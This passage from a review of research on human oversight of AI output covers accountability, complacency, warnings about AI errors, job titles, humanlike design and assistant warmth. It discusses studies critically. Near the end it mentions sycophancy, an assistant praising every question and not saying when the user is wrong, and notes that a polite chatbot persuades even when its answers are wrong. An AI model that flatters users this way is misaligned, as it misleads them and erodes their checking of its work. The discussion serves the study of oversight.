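| An email about a car sale (239 people) | An online-only offer is also valid in the showroom | 6.32 / 3.56 | × 1.40 |

"Complacency" here is a questionnaire score for neglecting to check the AI's output. It rose by 0.2 to 0.3 points for each one-point drop in how accountable people felt, and people with higher scores accepted more errors. The score did not predict whether people accepted the two correct social media posts, so less complacent people weren't simply rejecting everything.

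Le and Kunz's results are less clear than their conclusion that weak accountability leads people to accept more errors. After accounting for complacency, they found no detectable further effect of felt accountability on accepting errors. For the post about free shipping, the estimated further effect was in the opposite direction to the effect through complacency and twice as large, so people who felt less accountable may have accepted that error slightly less often overall.

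The analyses also appear to use people's ratings of how accountable they felt, rather than the instructions they were randomly assigned. A conscientious person might feel more accountable and catch more errors whatever the instructions.

Even taken at face value, the effects are modest. Suppose someone given the strict instructions would accept an error 40% of the time. Through complacency alone, the lax instructions would raise that to about 47% for the car email, 43% for the feedback summary and 42% for the post about opening hours.

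The strict instructions combined an order to check, a duty to justify decisions and the prospect of a manager's review, so the experiments cannot show which of these mattered. In the flight simulator, telling students they must verify each instruction made no significant difference. This suggests that an order to check may do little without the other two.

Accountability may matter most when people are busy. In another experiment, participants processed a refund request in which the AI had failed to mention a missing charger. Feeling less accountable was clearly linked to complacency only when the procedure was complicated and participants imagined having several other urgent tasks.

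Working in a team can also weaken checking. Among participants acting as clinic coordinators, the more complacent were less willing to oversee the AI's work if their job was closely tied to a team's, but not if they worked independently. They may have assumed that a colleague would catch any mistake. Companies might therefore get more careful checking by naming one reviewer for each document instead of making a whole team responsible.

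The reviewer may still need to consult colleagues. In *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026), people were less inclined to ask colleagues for help when they used AI in a personal workspace than in a shared one. The role given to the AI made no significant difference. A shared workspace might help a writer keep asking a colleague to check her work, though the study measured intentions, not errors.

What people are held accountable for may also matter. In the last of Le and Kunz's experiments, an AI-written letter blamed a customer's power supply for a fault that probably came from the television itself. Some participants expected their employer to judge them on whether they followed the claims procedure, and others on the result. More complacent participants tended to put more trust in wrong output if they were in the procedure group, but not if they were in the results group. This is a reason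 not to treat a completed checklist as proof of careful checking. However, the two groups did not differ detectably at an average level of complacency, so there is little sign that judging people on results helped overall.

None of these experiments varied the AI's role. They cannot show whether firmer accountability would have helped the managers who found fewer errors in ALEX-3's documents.

### Warning people that the AI makes mistakes

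A warning is much easier to introduce than a new system of accountability. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), Vicente and Matute tested two kinds of warning in a simulated medical task. Participants classified tissue samples for an invented disease by judging whether each had more dark or light cells. They classified 60 samples with an AI's recommendations and then 25 without them. The AI was wrong on ten of the 60, all ten with the same 60:40 mix of cells, and right on the rest. Participants who received a warning saw it once, before the task.

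The table gives approximate error rates for the type of sample that the AI got wrong:

| Experiment | What people read beforehand | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| | 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 2 (198 people) | AI can be biased and make errors | 17% | 14% |
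| | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 (243 people) | AI can be biased and make errors | 32% | 15% |
| | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| | The same warning, but no AI in either phase | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute conclude from the first experiment that companies should emphasize an AI's errors more than its accuracy. But the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups did not differ significantly. The clearest difference was between the "20% wrong" group and the group that read nothing about accuracy, and it appeared only in the second half of the trials with the AI.

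The general warning cut errors by nearly half in the second experiment, but barely helped in the third while the AI was on. The researchers argue that it still helped after the AI was turned off, because only the unwarned group then made significantly more errors than people who had never used the AI. This evidence is indirect, since the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other. A rough but steadier estimate, calculated by combining the published averages from both experiments, is that the warning reduced errors by about 9 percentage points with the AI on (95% confidence interval 1 to 16) and about 12 points once it was off (5 to 18).

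The task took about 13 or 14 minutes, so the experiments show only that a warning's effect can last for one short session. An office worker who sees the same notice under every answer for a year might stop reading it.

The warning did not make people reject good advice. In the first experiment, error rates on the other samples were similar in all three groups. But the AI still strongly influenced people who had been warned. In the third experiment, warned participants made eight times as many errors on the critical samples as people without the AI, who got 96% of them right.

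Most participants seemed to know that the AI was unreliable. In the third experiment, 85% of the warned group and 81% of the unwarned group said they had noticed errors, and they estimated the error rate at around 20%, close to the true 17%. They still followed some of its wrong recommendations. Overestimating the AI's accuracy may therefore not be the main reason people miss its errors, so showing the writer her assistant's track record may help less than one would expect.

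These errors were also easy to see, so a warning only had to persuade people to trust what they saw. The writer, however, usually has to look up a version number to know whether it is wrong. Vicente and Matute also describe an earlier study by Vered and colleagues in which people followed an AI's wrong advice despite a warning about its limitations.

A reminder can also be about the AI's character. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026), Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues asked 149 people in India and the United States to write short texts on topics such as a favorite food, using an AI that suggested wording. Some participants first saw a chart of the AI's supposed values on matters such as religion and trust. The chart reduced the AI-written share of the final text by an average of 20%.

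Most of the AI's suggestions were unrelated to the values in the chart, so the chart may have worked by making people generally warier or by encouraging them to write more themselves. But a personal essay about food has few errors to catch. The writer could use less of her assistant's text and still leave in the wrong command.

### Job titles and human touches

The modest title "assistant" might seem likely to discourage people from deferring to an AI. In *When does the “assistant” heuristic work?* (2025), Yanit compared "assistant" with higher-status titles in three experiments with about 300 people each. Participants read a description of an AI service, accompanied by a screenshot in two of the experiments, and rated how willing they would be to use it.

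| Titles compared | Willingness to use the "assistant" (1–7) | Willingness to use the higher-status AI (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Task assistant / task manager | 5.14 | 5.46 |
| Teaching assistant / teacher | 5.22 | 5.54 |
| Credit assistant / credit analyst | 5.02 | 4.63 |

People preferred the manager and the teacher but not the credit analyst. Yanit attributes the reversal to the stakes, since a separate group had rated managing credit scores as the most critical of these tasks. However, the stakes varied only between experiments, which also differed in subject, titles and the use of a screenshot. Participants also saw little difference in rank between the credit assistant and the credit analyst (0.4 points on the scale, compared with 1.4 between the task assistant and the task manager).

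All the differences were small, and nobody used the AI or reviewed its work. Still, the results suggest that the label "assistant" affects how appealing people find an AI. If Yanit is right about the stakes, the label makes an AI more appealing for the tasks where a missed error would do the most harm.

Removing a name or a picture may have little effect by itself. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) compared eight versions of a chatbot. The most humanlike was called David, had a photograph and wrote like a person. The most machinelike was called bot#15789, had a picture of a computer and wrote in a distant, procedural style. Writing style did the most to make the chatbot seem human, but all the design differences together explained only 1.6% of the variation in how humanlike people found it.

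Making an assistant less humanlike may not reduce how much people rely on it if they rely on it because they think it is good at its job. In an experiment with about 2,400 people in several countries, *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) found that a more humanlike and sociable chatbot seemed more human but not significantly more intelligent or competent. In Egypt, India and Japan, it did not seem significantly more human either.

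There are still reasons to try a plainer style. *Humanizing Machines* (2025), a review of humanlike design, cites evidence that emotional language and the word "I" make AI output seem more credible and less risky. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* suggests that a neutral, factual tone may reduce misleading impressions. Ibrahim and colleagues propose toning down visual cues such as typing indicators and text that appears word by word. These suggestions are reasonable, but they come without evidence that following them helps people catch more errors.

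Many chatbots let users adjust the tone by choosing a style or writing an instruction. *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026) tested a research chatbot whose personality users could set. Participants trusted automation more after using it than before, and many treated it like a human partner. The rise in trust might only reflect a good experience with a working chatbot. But if people use such settings to create an assistant they like, the settings could worsen any problem that warmth causes. Users could also choose a blunt style, though those most attached to an assistant may be the least likely to do so.

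### The case for a friendly assistant

Friendliness has benefits. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* cites research in which people responded more favorably to AI that seemed warm and competent. In two of Yanit's three experiments, on task management and credit, people who rated the AI one point warmer were about 0.2 points more willing to use it, after allowing for how competent it seemed. Warmth made no detectable difference in the third, on a teaching AI, and competence mattered more than warmth in all three.

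A brusque assistant can also put people off. *Every(bot) Makes Mistakes* (2026) describes a study by Cox and colleagues in which a direct tone provoked negative reactions, while a polite chatbot caused the least anger and surprise. The polite chatbot was also the most persuasive, which is an advantage only when its answers are right.

Willingness to use the assistant matters because people often do better work with a fallible aid than without one. Suppose that writers who use an assistant start with five wrong commands in every 100 and catch 60% of them, leaving two. A plainer tone raises their recall to 65%, which leaves 1.75. But one writer in ten dislikes the new tone, stops using the assistant and leaves five errors in every 100 commands when working alone. The average is then

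0.9 × 1.75 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.08

These numbers are invented, but they show how a change that improves checking could still let slightly more errors through.

A friendly manner might even help people check. If the writer doesn't understand why a command needs administrator rights, she may be more willing to say so to a patient assistant than to one that makes her feel foolish. Its answer could reveal a misunderstanding that she would otherwise carry into the guide. This benefit is plausible, but these studies did not measure whether warmth makes people ask more questions or admit confusion. The benefit would also depend on the assistant correcting her instead of agreeing.

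### Does removing warmth improve error detection?

None of these experiments clearly shows that people catch more errors when an assistant is less warm. The best evidence is the first Dutch experiment, in which people agreed with fewer of the neutral chatbot's wrong answers, but the second experiment did not support that result.

The case for removing sycophancy is stronger. A company could tell the assistant to stay courteous but stop praising every question and say plainly when the user is wrong. It would need to test the result, because such instructions can deprive users of reassurance they deserve, and a writer who no longer gets a clear "yes" to a correct command may waste time checking it again.
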